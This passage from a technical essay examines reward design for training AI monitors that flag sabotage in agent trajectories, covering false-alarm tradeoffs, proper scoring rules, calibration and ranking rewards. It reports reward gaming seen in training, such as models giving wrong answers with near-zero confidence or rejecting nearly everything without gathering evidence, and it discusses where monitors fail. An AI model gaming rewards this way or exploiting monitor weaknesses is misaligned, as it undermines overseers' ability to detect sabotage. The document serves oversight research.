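At the best solution, $\lambda$ is the number of points of TPR the monitor would gain if the limit on the FPR rose by one point. For example, the monitor that catches 80 of 100 attacks among 10,000 trajectories at an FPR of 2% might catch 85 if the limit were 3%. Then $\lambda$ would be about 5 and the implied ratio would be 99/5, or about 20 to 1, because the looser limit adds 99 false alarms and catches 5 more attacks. A team that keeps the limit at 2% is deciding that catching one more attack isn't worth 20 more false alarms, and it can check whether it agrees with that tradeoff.

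The same 2% limit implies a very different ratio on data that is half sabotage. With $\lambda$ still at 5, the ratio is 1 to 5, so a false alarm counts five times as much as a missed attack. A developer who copied a ratio from a deployment estimate into the reward for balanced training data would therefore get a monitor that flags far more than intended.

The implied ratio also changes as the monitor improves, because $\lambda$ depends on how many more attacks the monitor could catch by flagging a little more, so a reward with fixed penalties will not hold the FPR at 2% throughout training. Tian and Feng's algorithms search for $\lambda$ instead of fixing it in advance. A developer using reinforcement learning could similarly measure the FPR on held-out benign trajectories at regular intervals, raising the penalty for false alarms when the FPR is above the limit and lowering it when the FPR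 is below.

Even then, the limit holds only approximately. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) notes that nobody can observe the true error rates, so a learned classifier can at best meet the limit with high probability. With the 620 benign trajectories that Ben-Levi and colleagues used, a measured FPR of 2% is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 3%.

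### Experiments that changed the costs

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, provide a controlled comparison with GRPO. They trained Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter model that judges whether a program correctly solves a competitive-programming problem. A faulty program corresponds to a sabotage trajectory, and a rejection corresponds to a flag. In two otherwise matched runs, the penalty for accepting a faulty program was either 0 or 0.5. The paper gives precision and recall for accepted programs, which convert into these rates:

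| Test problems | Penalty | TPR (faulty programs rejected) | FPR (correct programs rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 89.0% (374 of 420) | 23.3% (49 of 210) |
| Hard | 0.5 | 92.6% (389 of 420) | 37.1% (78 of 210) |
| Easy | 0 | 98.9% (178 of 180) | 11.1% (10 of 90) |
| Easy | 0.5 | 100% (180 of 180) | 16.7% (15 of 90) |

With the penalty, the model caught 15 more faulty programs on the hard problems and rejected 29 more correct ones. Both changes are in the direction the threshold formula predicts, and there is no sign that the model became better at telling faulty programs from correct ones. Deng and colleagues chose a penalty of 0 for the final Arbiter because a wrong rejection can throw away a correct solution. Each setting was run only once, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

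The 0.5 penalty for accepting a faulty program matters because of how the rest of the reward is divided. Accepting a correct program earns 1. Rejecting a faulty one can also earn 1, but only 0.05 of that is for the verdict, and most of the rest depends on finding an input that makes the program fail. Suppose the model suspects a program is faulty but can't find such an input. Counting only the credit for the verdict, a wrong rejection loses 1 and a wrong acceptance loses 0.05, so the model should reject only if it is more than 95% sure that the program is faulty. The penalty raises the loss from a wrong acceptance to 0.55, which lowers the threshold to about 65%. Rewarding a monitor for evidence as well as the verdict would likewise change the ratio between the two losses, even if the developer left the penalties unchanged.

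Ferdous and colleagues ran a larger comparison on a much simpler task. They trained small networks to detect ransomware from 103 measurements of each program's behaviour, using 1,000 ransomware programs and 1,000 benign ones. Across 480 training runs, they compared their unequal reward with one that gave +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. On average, the unequal reward cut the share of ransomware missed by 43% and raised the FPR by 0.20 percentage points.

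Individual results were less favourable. For one random seed, the best configurations of the algorithm the team eventually selected missed 0.8% of the ransomware with the unequal reward, down from 1.3% with the equal one, but the FPR rose from 0.6% to 1.7%. Another algorithm, A2C, directly adjusts the probability of each output, as GRPO does. For two of the seeds, its best configurations missed slightly more ransomware with the unequal reward than with the equal one. The experiment also moved the threshold only from 1/2 to 1/3, and most of the detectors were already right about 98% of the time or more, so it provides little evidence about a ratio of 20 to 1 on a task where monitors often fail.

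*MedGuardBench* (2026) used GRPO to train a model that checks whether medication advice is safe. The reward was based on the model's verdict, the risks it named and several penalties. The GRPO-trained model found the largest share of unsafe cases, while a model trained with a different method had the highest accuracy. That result would be consistent with a reward that favours flagging, but the comparison is between training methods, so we can't tell from it what the penalties contributed.

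### A reward that pays for silence

In some applications, false alarms are the error to avoid. In *Perceive Before Reasoning*, Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a phone assistant to decide whether to offer unrequested help. Needless offers annoy people, so the reward adds 6.0 when the assistant correctly stays silent and subtracts 1.5 when it interrupts for no reason.

These numbers favour silence less heavily than they seem to, because a correct offer of help can earn up to 3.0 points for choosing the right functions, 2.5 for filling in their arguments and 0.2 for covering everything the user needed. Counting only these constants, a needless interruption loses 7.5 points and a missed opportunity to help loses up to 5.7, so the assistant should speak up when the probability that the user wants help is above about 57%. Without the 6.0 bonus, the threshold would be about 21%. Most of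 the bonus offsets the points that only an offer of help can earn.

The threshold also depends on how good the help will be. If the assistant can expect only half of the 5.7 points, it should wait until it is about 72% sure. A monitor that earns extra reward for describing an attack correctly would have the same problem, because it would lose less by staying silent about attacks it could detect but not explain, which may well be the subtle ones.

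With GRPO, the finished system interrupted needlessly in 7.21% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 15.56% without GRPO. This comparison tests the whole training stage, including its choice of examples, so it can't isolate the effect of the 6.0 or the −1.5. Ding and colleagues set the constants on development data so that better outputs would get higher rewards, and did not test them separately. The system also often stayed silent when the user needed help. Such cases made up 34.8% of all samples on the screenshot-based tasks, partly because a separate filter stopped some of them from reaching the trained model.

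### Costs that cannot change after training

If a monitor gives only a verdict, the relative weight of missed attacks and false alarms is fixed during training. A team that later loses half its reviewers has to retrain the monitor with a new weighting or keep a separate monitor for each weighting it might need.

The filter in Ding and colleagues' system avoids this problem. It is a small model, trained with supervised learning, that estimates the probability that the user wants help. After training, the researchers chose its threshold to minimize needless interruptions while still passing on at least 90% of the cases that needed help. Across five random seeds, the share passed on averaged 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The threshold averaged 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so no single threshold fixed in advance would have kept the rate that steady.

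The other limitation of a verdict reward is that it penalizes near misses and confident errors equally. The monitor loses 20 for missing a sabotage trajectory, whether it looked 4% or 0.01% likely to be sabotage. It loses 1 for a false alarm, whether the trajectory looked 5% or 95% likely to be sabotage. The monitor therefore has no incentive to distinguish between cases on the same side of the threshold, although reviewers with 278 flags, only 80 of which are real attacks, would want to know which to read first.

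Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts can also stop it from looking for evidence. Deng and colleagues tried this in a diagnostic run where 85% of the training programs were faulty, so a model could do well by rejecting almost everything. The model's training reward rose, but its validation accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one.

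Based on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, Elkan advises learning the probabilities first and applying the costs afterwards. For a monitor trained with reinforcement learning, this requires a reward for the suspicion score itself that covers many possible cost ratios at once.

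## Rewarding a calibrated suspicion score

A team that uses a suspicion score can change its threshold later without retraining the monitor, and this only requires the scores to rank cases correctly. If the scores are also calibrated, the team can compute the threshold from how bad each kind of error is, as in the 1/21 example, and review the riskiest cases first. A 5% chance of sabotage by an agent with administrator rights may deserve attention before a 40% chance in an isolated sandbox, but the team can only make that comparison if the scores behave like probabilities.

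To get such scores, the developer needs a reward that is highest on average when the monitor states the true probability. Some obvious rewards don't meet this condition. Suppose the monitor loses $|q-y|$, the distance between its score $q$ and the label $y$, which is 1 for sabotage and 0 for benign. On a trajectory with a 3% chance of being sabotage, a score of 0.03 loses 0.058 on average and a score of 0 loses only 0.03, so the monitor would learn to give a score of 0. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that this reward always favours 0 or 1, and that among powers of the distance only the square avoids the problem.

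### The Brier and logarithmic rewards

The squared distance gives the Brier reward, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts:

$$R = -(q-y)^2.$$

If the true probability is $p$, the monitor loses $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $q^2$ with probability $1-p$. Its expected reward is therefore

$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on the score, and the first is zero only when $q = p$. Reporting the true probability therefore maximizes the expected reward, and any other score lowers the expected reward by the square of its distance from the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when the true probability is the single best answer.

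*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used this reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model that reads a question about a future event and states the probability that the event will happen. A suspicion score has the same form, with sabotage as the event. Outputs with no readable probability also need a reward. One version of the experiment gave them −1, the worst Brier reward, and another gave them −0.25, which is what a score of 0.5 earns whatever the label. Even with the milder penalty, the model gains nothing by leaving out the probability, because an honest score earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is never below −0.25.

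The logarithmic reward is the logarithm of the probability that the monitor gave to the correct label:

$$R = y \ln q + (1-y)\ln(1-q).$$

The slope of its expected value is $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q=p$, so this rule is strictly proper too. The two rules penalize wrong scores differently, especially near 0.

| True probability | Score | Cost under Brier | Cost under the logarithm |
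|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.0009 | infinite |
| 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.073 |
| 0.50 | 0.529 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |

A developer can multiply either reward by any constant, so the penalties are best compared within a column. The Brier reward penalizes an error of 0.029 equally at the bottom and in the middle of the scale, while the logarithmic reward penalizes it more than 40 times as much at the bottom. This matters for a monitor with a threshold of 1/21, because it mostly needs to distinguish between probabilities such as 0.001, 0.03 and 0.1.

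The Brier incentive near 0 is also hard to learn from. Suppose 100 trajectories each have a 3% chance of being sabotage. A score of 0.001 earns 0.0009 more than a score of 0.03 on each of the 97 or so benign trajectories, but 0.057 less on each of the three or so attacks. The incentive to report 0.03 comes entirely from those attacks, so a monitor that happens to see few of them will drift towards 0. GRPO's rescaling of rewards can make this worse.

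### Every proper scoring rule averages over thresholds

A score of 0.03 amounts to a whole set of verdicts. It means "flag" for anyone whose threshold is below 0.03 and "do not flag" for everyone else. A developer can therefore score it by checking the verdict at every threshold $c$ and adding up the costs. Scale the two costs so that they sum to 1. By the formula for the threshold, a false alarm then costs $c$ and a missed attack costs $1-c$, which at $c = 1/21$ is the familiar ratio of 20 to 1. With a weight $w(c)$ on each threshold, the total losses are

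$$L(\text{sabotage}, q) = \int_q^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad L(\text{benign}, q) = \int_0^q c\,w(c)\,dc.$$

The first integral covers the thresholds where the monitor would miss the attack, and the second covers those where it would raise a false alarm.

Any nonnegative weight gives a proper rule, and essentially every proper rule has this form. Schervish (1989) proved the general result for human forecasters in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*. That result includes all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions as special cases. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a proof that is easier to follow but makes stronger assumptions. Buja and colleagues worked out what the result means for training classifiers.

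The Brier reward has a constant weight, and with $w = 2$ the first integral is $(1-q)^2$ and the second is $q^2$. The logarithmic reward has the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which makes the integrals $-\ln q$ and $-\ln(1-q)$. A reward for verdicts alone, with one fixed pair of costs, puts all its weight on a single threshold. It is proper but not strictly proper, because all scores on the same side of the threshold receive the same reward.

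This also explains why the penalty in the worked example is small. When the monitor states $q$ and the true probability is $p$, it gives the wrong verdict only at thresholds $c$ between the two, and at each of these it loses $|p-c|$ on average. If it states 0 when the true probability is 0.03, its verdict is wrong only at thresholds between 0 and 0.03, which carry just 3% of the Brier reward's weight.

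The logarithmic score puts far more weight on low thresholds, but it puts just as much on high ones, and the weight grows without limit toward both ends. Buja and colleagues warn that this emphasis on the extremes can make a model perform poorly at both. For a monitor, the emphasis on high thresholds is mostly wasted, because a reviewer will read a trajectory whether it scores 0.99 or 0.999.

### Putting the weight where the threshold is

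A developer who knows roughly where the threshold will be can choose the weight to match. Buja and colleagues propose the Beta family,

$$w(c) \propto c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1},$$

and set $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ to the threshold of interest. Raising both numbers in the same proportion concentrates the weight more tightly around it. The Brier reward is the case $\alpha=\beta=1$, and the logarithm is the case $\alpha=\beta=0$.

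For a threshold of 1/21, one simple choice is $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=20$, so that $w(c)=20(1-c)^{19}$. The integrals then give

$$L(\text{sabotage}, q) = \tfrac{20}{21}(1-q)^{21}, \qquad L(\text{benign}, q) = \tfrac{1}{21} - (1-q)^{20} + \tfrac{20}{21}(1-q)^{21}.$$

The reward is minus the loss. A score of 0 on an attack loses 20/21 and a score of 1 on benign work loses 1/21, so the penalties for the two worst errors are again in a 20 to 1 ratio. About 88% of the weight lies below 0.1, compared with 10% for Brier. Reporting 0 when the probability is 0.03 lowers the expected reward by 0.0075, about eight times as much as under Brier, although the largest possible penalty is slightly smaller.

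The tailored rule gives the monitor almost no incentive to be accurate at high scores. If a trajectory has a 90% chance of being sabotage and the monitor gives it a score of 0.5, the expected reward falls by less than a millionth. Both scores lead to a flag, but reviewers who read the highest scores first would lose much of the benefit of that ordering. Since a sum of proper rules is also proper, the developer can mix the tailored rule with the Brier score. An equal mix reduces the expected reward by 0.0042 for the error at 0.03 and by 0.08 for the error at 0.9.

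It is uncertain how much tailoring would help a language model. Buja and colleagues expect it to help most with models too simple to get the probabilities right everywhere, such as linear ones, and less with flexible models. A language model is flexible, but it also learns from a limited number of noisy updates, and a larger penalty for errors near the threshold gives those updates a stronger signal there. Label errors also limit what tailoring can do. If 5% of benign trajectories are labeled as sabotage, the score with the highest expected reward never falls below 0.05, so weight below that point doesn't help. I would treat plain Brier as the baseline that a tailored rule has to beat on held-out trajectories.

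### Confidence in an answer

The best-known experiment with a Brier reward for language models trains something slightly different from a suspicion score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model answer a question, discuss what might be wrong with its answer, and state its confidence $q$ that the answer was correct. Their method, RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, pays

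$$R = z - (q-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and the model says so, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts in two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They compared RLCR with a reward for correctness alone, and with a second model trained by supervised learning to predict whether the first model's answers were correct.

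| Method | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus supervised classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the gain came from the reward, since merely asking the model trained for correctness to discuss its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR still had an error of 0.21, so a monitor trained this way may be poorly calibrated on new kinds of agent work.

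The classifier is as relevant here as RLCR because its task is closer to a monitor's. It reads a problem and another model's finished work and estimates the probability that the work is correct, whereas the RLCR model judges its own work. On mathematics problems, both had a calibration error of 0.10, but the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR reached 0.78 only after a short round of SFT on written analyses of uncertainty, and its accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

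### Why the logarithm fails for answers and works for monitors

Damani and colleagues also prove that the logarithm cannot simply replace the Brier term in their reward. A model can always write a nonsense answer and state a confidence of 0. It earns nothing for correctness, but it also pays no calibration penalty, so its total is 0. Under the logarithm, an honest answer with probability $p$ of being right earns

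$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Under the logarithmic score, an honest attempt at $p=0.5$ has an expected reward of −0.19, which is less than the 0 for the nonsense answer. The honest attempt does better only when the model is more than about 65% sure. Under the Brier score, its expected reward is $p^2$, which is never below 0. In general, a scoring rule avoids rewarding nonsense over an honest attempt if the penalty for stating probability $p$ after a correct answer, minus the penalty for stating it after a wrong one, is never more than the reward for correctness. For the Brier score this gap is $1-2p$, which never exceeds the correctness reward of 1. For the logarithmic score the gap grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no finite reward for correctness is large enough.

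Without a reward for correctness, even the Brier score has this flaw, because an answer with probability $p$ of being correct loses $p(1-p)$ on average when its confidence is reported honestly, while an answer certain to be wrong loses nothing if given zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports four comparisons in which training on the Brier score alone left accuracy below 2% and calibration error below 0.01, as one would expect from models that have learned to give wrong answers with almost no confidence. Rewarding accuracy minus the Brier penalty, as RLCR does, gave accuracies of 76% and 71% in two of the comparisons but only 19% in a third.

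A monitor that outputs only a suspicion score cannot write anything that makes the case easier to predict, because the label was settled before it read the trajectory. Either rule is therefore suitable for training it.

A monitor that states a verdict and its confidence in that verdict is also safe, but for a different reason. If "sabotage" has a 3% chance of being right, "benign" has a 97% chance. The calibration penalty for an honest confidence is the same for both verdicts, so the reward for correctness favours the likelier one. But this format has no advantage over a suspicion score. "Benign, 97% sure" contains the same information as a score of 0.03, and a reward that counts both kinds of error equally moves the verdict's threshold to 0.5. The escape returns if the monitor has to name the harmful step and state its confidence in that answer, because it can always name a step that is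 certainly harmless.

A developer can ask the monitor for separate probabilities, such as one for sabotage and one for faked test results, and add up their Brier penalties. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) uses a similar sum for models that list several possible answers, such as diagnoses, each with its own confidence.

### Keeping the logarithmic penalty finite

A monitor still faces the problem that the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. If the monitor scores a trajectory 0 and the label says sabotage, the penalty is infinite, and one such case ruins the whole update. The usual remedy is to limit the score's range. If scores must stay between 0.001 and 0.999, the largest penalty is about 6.9. That is still ten times the penalty for a score of 0.5, whereas under Brier the largest penalty is only four times the penalty for 0.5. Damani and colleagues mention earlier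 work by Stangel and others that trained language models with such a clipped logarithm.

The lower limit on the score must be below any threshold the team might want to use. With a limit of 0.01, every trajectory that is less than 1% likely to be sabotage gets the same score. This is harmless at a threshold of 1/21, but at a threshold of 1/1,000 every trajectory would be flagged.

Wrong labels are the main reason not to set the limit too loosely. When a benign trajectory is mislabelled as sabotage, the monitor that judged it most accurately gets the largest penalty. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) designs small models to sort legal documents and trains them on the sum of the logarithmic and Brier losses. The logarithmic loss strongly corrects confident mistakes, and the paper adds the Brier loss so that a few mislabelled examples don't dominate. But the sum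 is still unbounded because the logarithmic loss is, so a monitor trained on it would still need a limit on its scores.

### Coarse scales and clustered scores

The rewards so far assume that the monitor can output any probability, but in practice it must use the scale in the prompt. Storf and colleagues used whole numbers from 1 to 10, which are 0.11 apart when spread evenly from 0 to 1. A monitor trained with the Brier reward would do best by picking the score nearest to its probability estimate, so any estimate below 5.6% would get the lowest score. The lowest threshold the team can use is therefore 5.6%, and the next is 16.7%.

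A scale from 0 to 100 is fine enough for a threshold near 1/21, but not for one near 1/1,000. The developer could also keep ten levels and space them unevenly, so that 1 stands for a probability of 0.001, 2 for 0.003, 3 for 0.01 and so on, and compute the reward from those probabilities.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that judge planned actions, uses the 0-to-100 scale. Its prompt describes the score as the probability that the trajectory contains something unethical, and calls for precise values instead of multiples of 5 or 10. It also defines 50 as having no idea, which conflicts with the probability definition when misconduct is rare. If 1% of trajectories are sabotage, a monitor with no idea should output 1. The prompt would start it at 50, and training with a proper scoring rule would push it toward 1.

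A finer scale only helps if the monitor uses it. Wang and colleagues explain why the clustering they found in stated confidence persists through reinforcement learning. Suppose the model chooses among a fixed list of scores, writing score $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. The update to its preference for that score is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for the score and $\bar{u}$ is the average over all the scores the model might write. A good score that the model rarely writes therefore gets only a small push.

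If a trajectory has a 30% chance of being sabotage, the right score is 0.30. Suppose a monitor writes 0.30 in 1% of its rollouts and 0.05 in the other 99%. Training then pushes it towards 0.30 about 25 times more weakly than if it wrote each score half the time. The monitor may also not sample 0.30 at all. The score appears in only about 4% of groups of four rollouts, and in about 28% of groups of 32, the number of rollouts per question that Damani and colleagues used.

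Such a model can still reduce its calibration error by shifting between the few values it usually gives until the average is right. When Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the RLCR reward, the calibration error fell but the AUROC did not rise. From an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. A monitor that learned in the same way would give scores that were plausible on average but of little help in deciding which trajectory to open.

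They address this with a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and compute the share that are correct. The target confidence for each answer is the average of that share and the answer's correctness (0 or 1). Since 61% of these targets would otherwise be 0 or 1, they draw equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learns the confidence from all the answers but learns the reasoning only from correct ones. The table gives the results of RLCR training on mathematics with and without this SFT stage.

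| Scale | AUROC, RLCR only | AUROC, SFT first | Calibration error, RLCR only | Calibration error, SFT first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0 to 9 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Without the SFT stage, reducing the step size from 0.05 to 0.01 made no difference. With SFT, steps of 0.01 gave clearly the lowest calibration error, but the ranking was hardly better than with steps of 0.05. On other subjects, the 0-to-9 scale had the lowest calibration error after SFT, 0.17 against 0.18 for steps of 0.01, so the need for low thresholds is a stronger reason to use very fine scales than these results are.

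The method would have to be adapted for monitors because it relies on each question's success rate over 50 answers, whereas a trajectory has only one label, however many times the monitor reads it. A developer would need another source of intermediate targets. For example, they could group trajectories that an existing monitor gives similar scores and use the share of sabotage in each group as the target.

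### Training on the scoring rule directly

If the label is known and the reward is a simple formula, it is fair to ask why anyone needs reinforcement learning to teach the score. Antunes and colleagues argue that they don't. They consider a model that assigns a probability $q_a$ to each option $a$, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and gets a reward of $y_a - q_a$, where $y_a$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the random picks, the policy-gradient update is

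$$\sum_a q_a\,(y_a-q_a)\,\nabla \ln q_a = \sum_a (y_a-q_a)\,\nabla q_a = -\tfrac12 \nabla \sum_a (q_a-y_a)^2.$$

With two options, sabotage and benign, half the sum on the right is the Brier penalty $(q-y)^2$. Reinforcement learning therefore follows the same gradient as supervised training on the Brier score, but the random picks add noise, whereas supervised training computes the gradient exactly. In their view, reinforcement learning is the right tool when the developer sees only the outcome of the option the model chose. For example, a misrouted document shows that one office was wrong but not which office was right. A labelled trajectory does show which option was right.

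Direct training also avoids the clustering. The developer reads $q$ from the probability the model assigns to the word "sabotage" instead of asking the model to write a number, so $q$ can take any value from the start.

The measured comparison slightly favours reinforcement learning. *SanSi* (2026) trained a decision model both ways, using the same kind of reward, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Reinforcement learning had the lower calibration error each time, at 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for the supervised loss. Accuracy was about equal, with differences between −0.9 and +0.3 points. Three seeds are few, and there is no algebraic reason to expect reinforcement learning to do better than a supervised loss that also follows the Brier score. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that sampling noise makes reinforcement learning clearly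 worse.

Miscalibration alone is also easy to fix after training. Antunes and colleagues use held-out data to fit a single number, the temperature, which moves all of a model's probabilities towards the middle or away from it. This doesn't change the order of a monitor's suspicion scores, so it can't fix a monitor that ranks trajectories badly. They also put bounds on the temperature, because fitting it on a calibration set where the model makes no mistakes would push the probabilities towards complete certainty. A developer with only a few dozen held-out attacks could easily end up with such a set.

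The argument for direct training is strongest for a monitor that outputs a number without reasoning first. A monitor that reasons first has no correct reasoning text to train on, but reinforcement learning can reward its reasoning for the score it leads to. The reasoning does seem to help. When Damani and colleagues made their trained model skip its discussion of uncertainty, the calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, although the output was less than half as long. The developer can also combine the two methods by training the final probability directly on the label and using reinforcement learning only for the reasoning that precedes it.

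## Rewarding the ranking of sabotage above benign work

A proper scoring rule evaluates each suspicion score separately. Reviewers with limited time usually start at the highest score and work down, so they most need attacks to score above benign work. A developer can reward this order directly by comparing the scores of different trajectories.

### Comparing every attack with every benign trajectory

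Suppose a sabotage trajectory scores $a$ and a benign one scores $b$. The pair earns

$$r(a,b) = 1 \text{ if } a>b, \qquad \tfrac12 \text{ if } a=b, \qquad 0 \text{ if } a<b.$$

*Ranking-PE* (2026) uses this pair score to choose prompts for models that read medical images. The score's average over all pairs of one positive and one negative case is the AUROC.

To train a monitor, the developer has to turn the pair scores into a reward for each rollout. The reward for a rollout on a sabotage trajectory is the share of benign rollouts in the batch with lower scores. The reward for a rollout on a benign trajectory is the share of sabotage rollouts in the batch with higher scores. Ties count half, and every batch needs both classes. Here is a batch of six trajectories with one rollout each.

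| Trajectory | Score | Comparisons | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage A | 0.9 | above all four benign | 1 |
| Sabotage B | 0.4 | above two, tied with one, below one | 0.625 |
| Benign C | 0.6 | below A, above B | 0.5 |
| Benign D | 0.4 | below A, tied with B | 0.75 |
| Benign E | 0.2 | below both | 1 |
| Benign F | 0.1 | below both | 1 |

The two sabotage rewards and the four benign rewards each average 0.8125, which is the AUROC because the monitor earned 6.5 points on eight pairs. Raising A's score from 0.9 to 0.99 would earn no more reward, while raising B's score above 0.6 would increase B's reward to 1. The incentive therefore comes entirely from pairs that are tied or in the wrong order.

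The two classes also need equal total weight in the update. If each rollout counts once, the four benign rollouts have twice the influence of the two sabotage ones, and the monitor gets more reward by scoring uncertain trajectories too low. Suppose one trajectory has a 50% chance of being sabotage and all the other scores are calibrated for this mix. The score with the highest expected reward for that trajectory is then 0.33. Near 0.33 there are two benign trajectories for every sabotage one, the same ratio as in the batch, so raising the score past them gains as much if the trajectory is sabotage as it loses if the trajectory is benign. Counting each sabotage rollout twice brings the best score back to 0.5.

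Ranking across a batch is fairly easy to add to GRPO. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) trains models whose confidence should show which of their answers to trust. It pools the rollouts from all the questions in a batch, ranks them by confidence, and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged. The ranking takes negligible computing time, and it can separate rollouts that a plain reward for correctness would treat alike. If a monitor gives a benign trajectory scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in four rollouts, a verdict reward with a threshold of 0.5 gives all four the same reward, which provides no training signal. A pair reward gives them different rewards as long as some sabotage rollouts score below 0.4.

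### Aiming at low false-positive rates

The AUROC gives every benign trajectory the same weight, including those that no reviewer would ever open. To concentrate on the low-FPR end, the developer can compare each attack with only the $k$ highest-scoring of the $n$ benign trajectories:

$$\frac{1}{k\,|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\ \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} r(s_i, s_j),$$

where $S$ is the set of sabotage trajectories. This average is the partial AUROC up to an FPR of $k/n$, divided by that limit, which is the form Storf and colleagues report. With $k=2$ in the batch above, only C and D remain for comparison. A still earns 1, but B falls to 0.25, and the average is 0.625. With $k=1$, A earns 1 and B earns 0.

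*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui et al., 2025) shows that two models can be almost equally good at picking the best attempt but differ in how well they rank all the attempts. The paper describes verifiers trained with SFT to read a coding agent's trajectory and estimate whether it solved the task. Using either of two verifiers to pick the best of several attempts raised the success rate by a similar amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUROCs differed by 0.095. This is possible because picking the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking.

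Shum and colleagues favour the full AUROC because they use their verifiers to reward an agent during training, where every score affects an update. An AUROC of 0.8 means that in one of every five pairs of a successful and a failed attempt, the failed attempt gets the higher reward. The partial AUROC is the better target for a monitor that only passes flags to reviewers, because the lower part of its ranking doesn't need to be right.

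Counting only the highest-scoring benign trajectories also makes the reward noisier. In a batch with 16 benign trajectories, one that scores above an attack reduces the reward for the attack's rollout by 1/16 under the full AUROC. If only the top four count, it reduces the reward by 1/4, and if only the top one counts, the rollout gets no reward. An FPR limit of 2% leaves one comparison for every 50 benign trajectories, so ten comparisons would require 500 benign trajectories in each batch. The developer could reach that number by including scores from recent batches, although these become outdated as the monitor changes. Benign trajectories outside the top $k$ also provide no signal until they score high enough to enter it.

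Label errors also gather among the highest-scoring benign trajectories. METR estimated that 6% of its presumed-benign runs were mislabelled. If a good monitor gave most of those runs high scores, the top 2% of "benign" trajectories could consist largely of real misconduct, and the reward would teach the monitor to score them lower. A developer should therefore have the highest-scoring benign trajectories checked by hand before training on them this way. Starting with the full AUROC and narrowing the comparison later would also keep the reward from depending on a few trajectories while the monitor's scores are still poor.

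### A translation evaluator trained on pairs

*Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on about 60,000 pairs of translations to train a translation evaluator. The model reads a source text and two translations, writes an analysis, and scores each translation from 0 to 100. The reward is 1 if the scores rank the translations in the same order as human ratings, and 0 if the order is wrong or the scores tie. Because the model scores each translation separately, it can later rate a single translation.

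This reward discourages ties more than $r(a,b)$ does. A model that can't tell which translation is better gets an average reward of 0.5 by guessing an order, but 0 by giving equal scores. Under $r(a,b)$, it would average 0.5 either way.

Order alone says little about quality. If the human scores are 100 and 0, a model that answers 100 and 99 gets the full reward. Tan and colleagues therefore use

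$$R = r_{\text{rank}}\,(1-\beta\psi),$$

where $r_{\text{rank}}$ is the reward for order, $\beta$ is a weight, and $\psi$ measures how far the two scores are from the human ones. It grows with the square of the error up to 5 points and linearly after that. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the added term raised accuracy at ranking whole translation systems from 87.6% to 89.1%, and accuracy on individual segments from 52.7% to 54.8%. These are small gains on one benchmark, but both are in the right direction.

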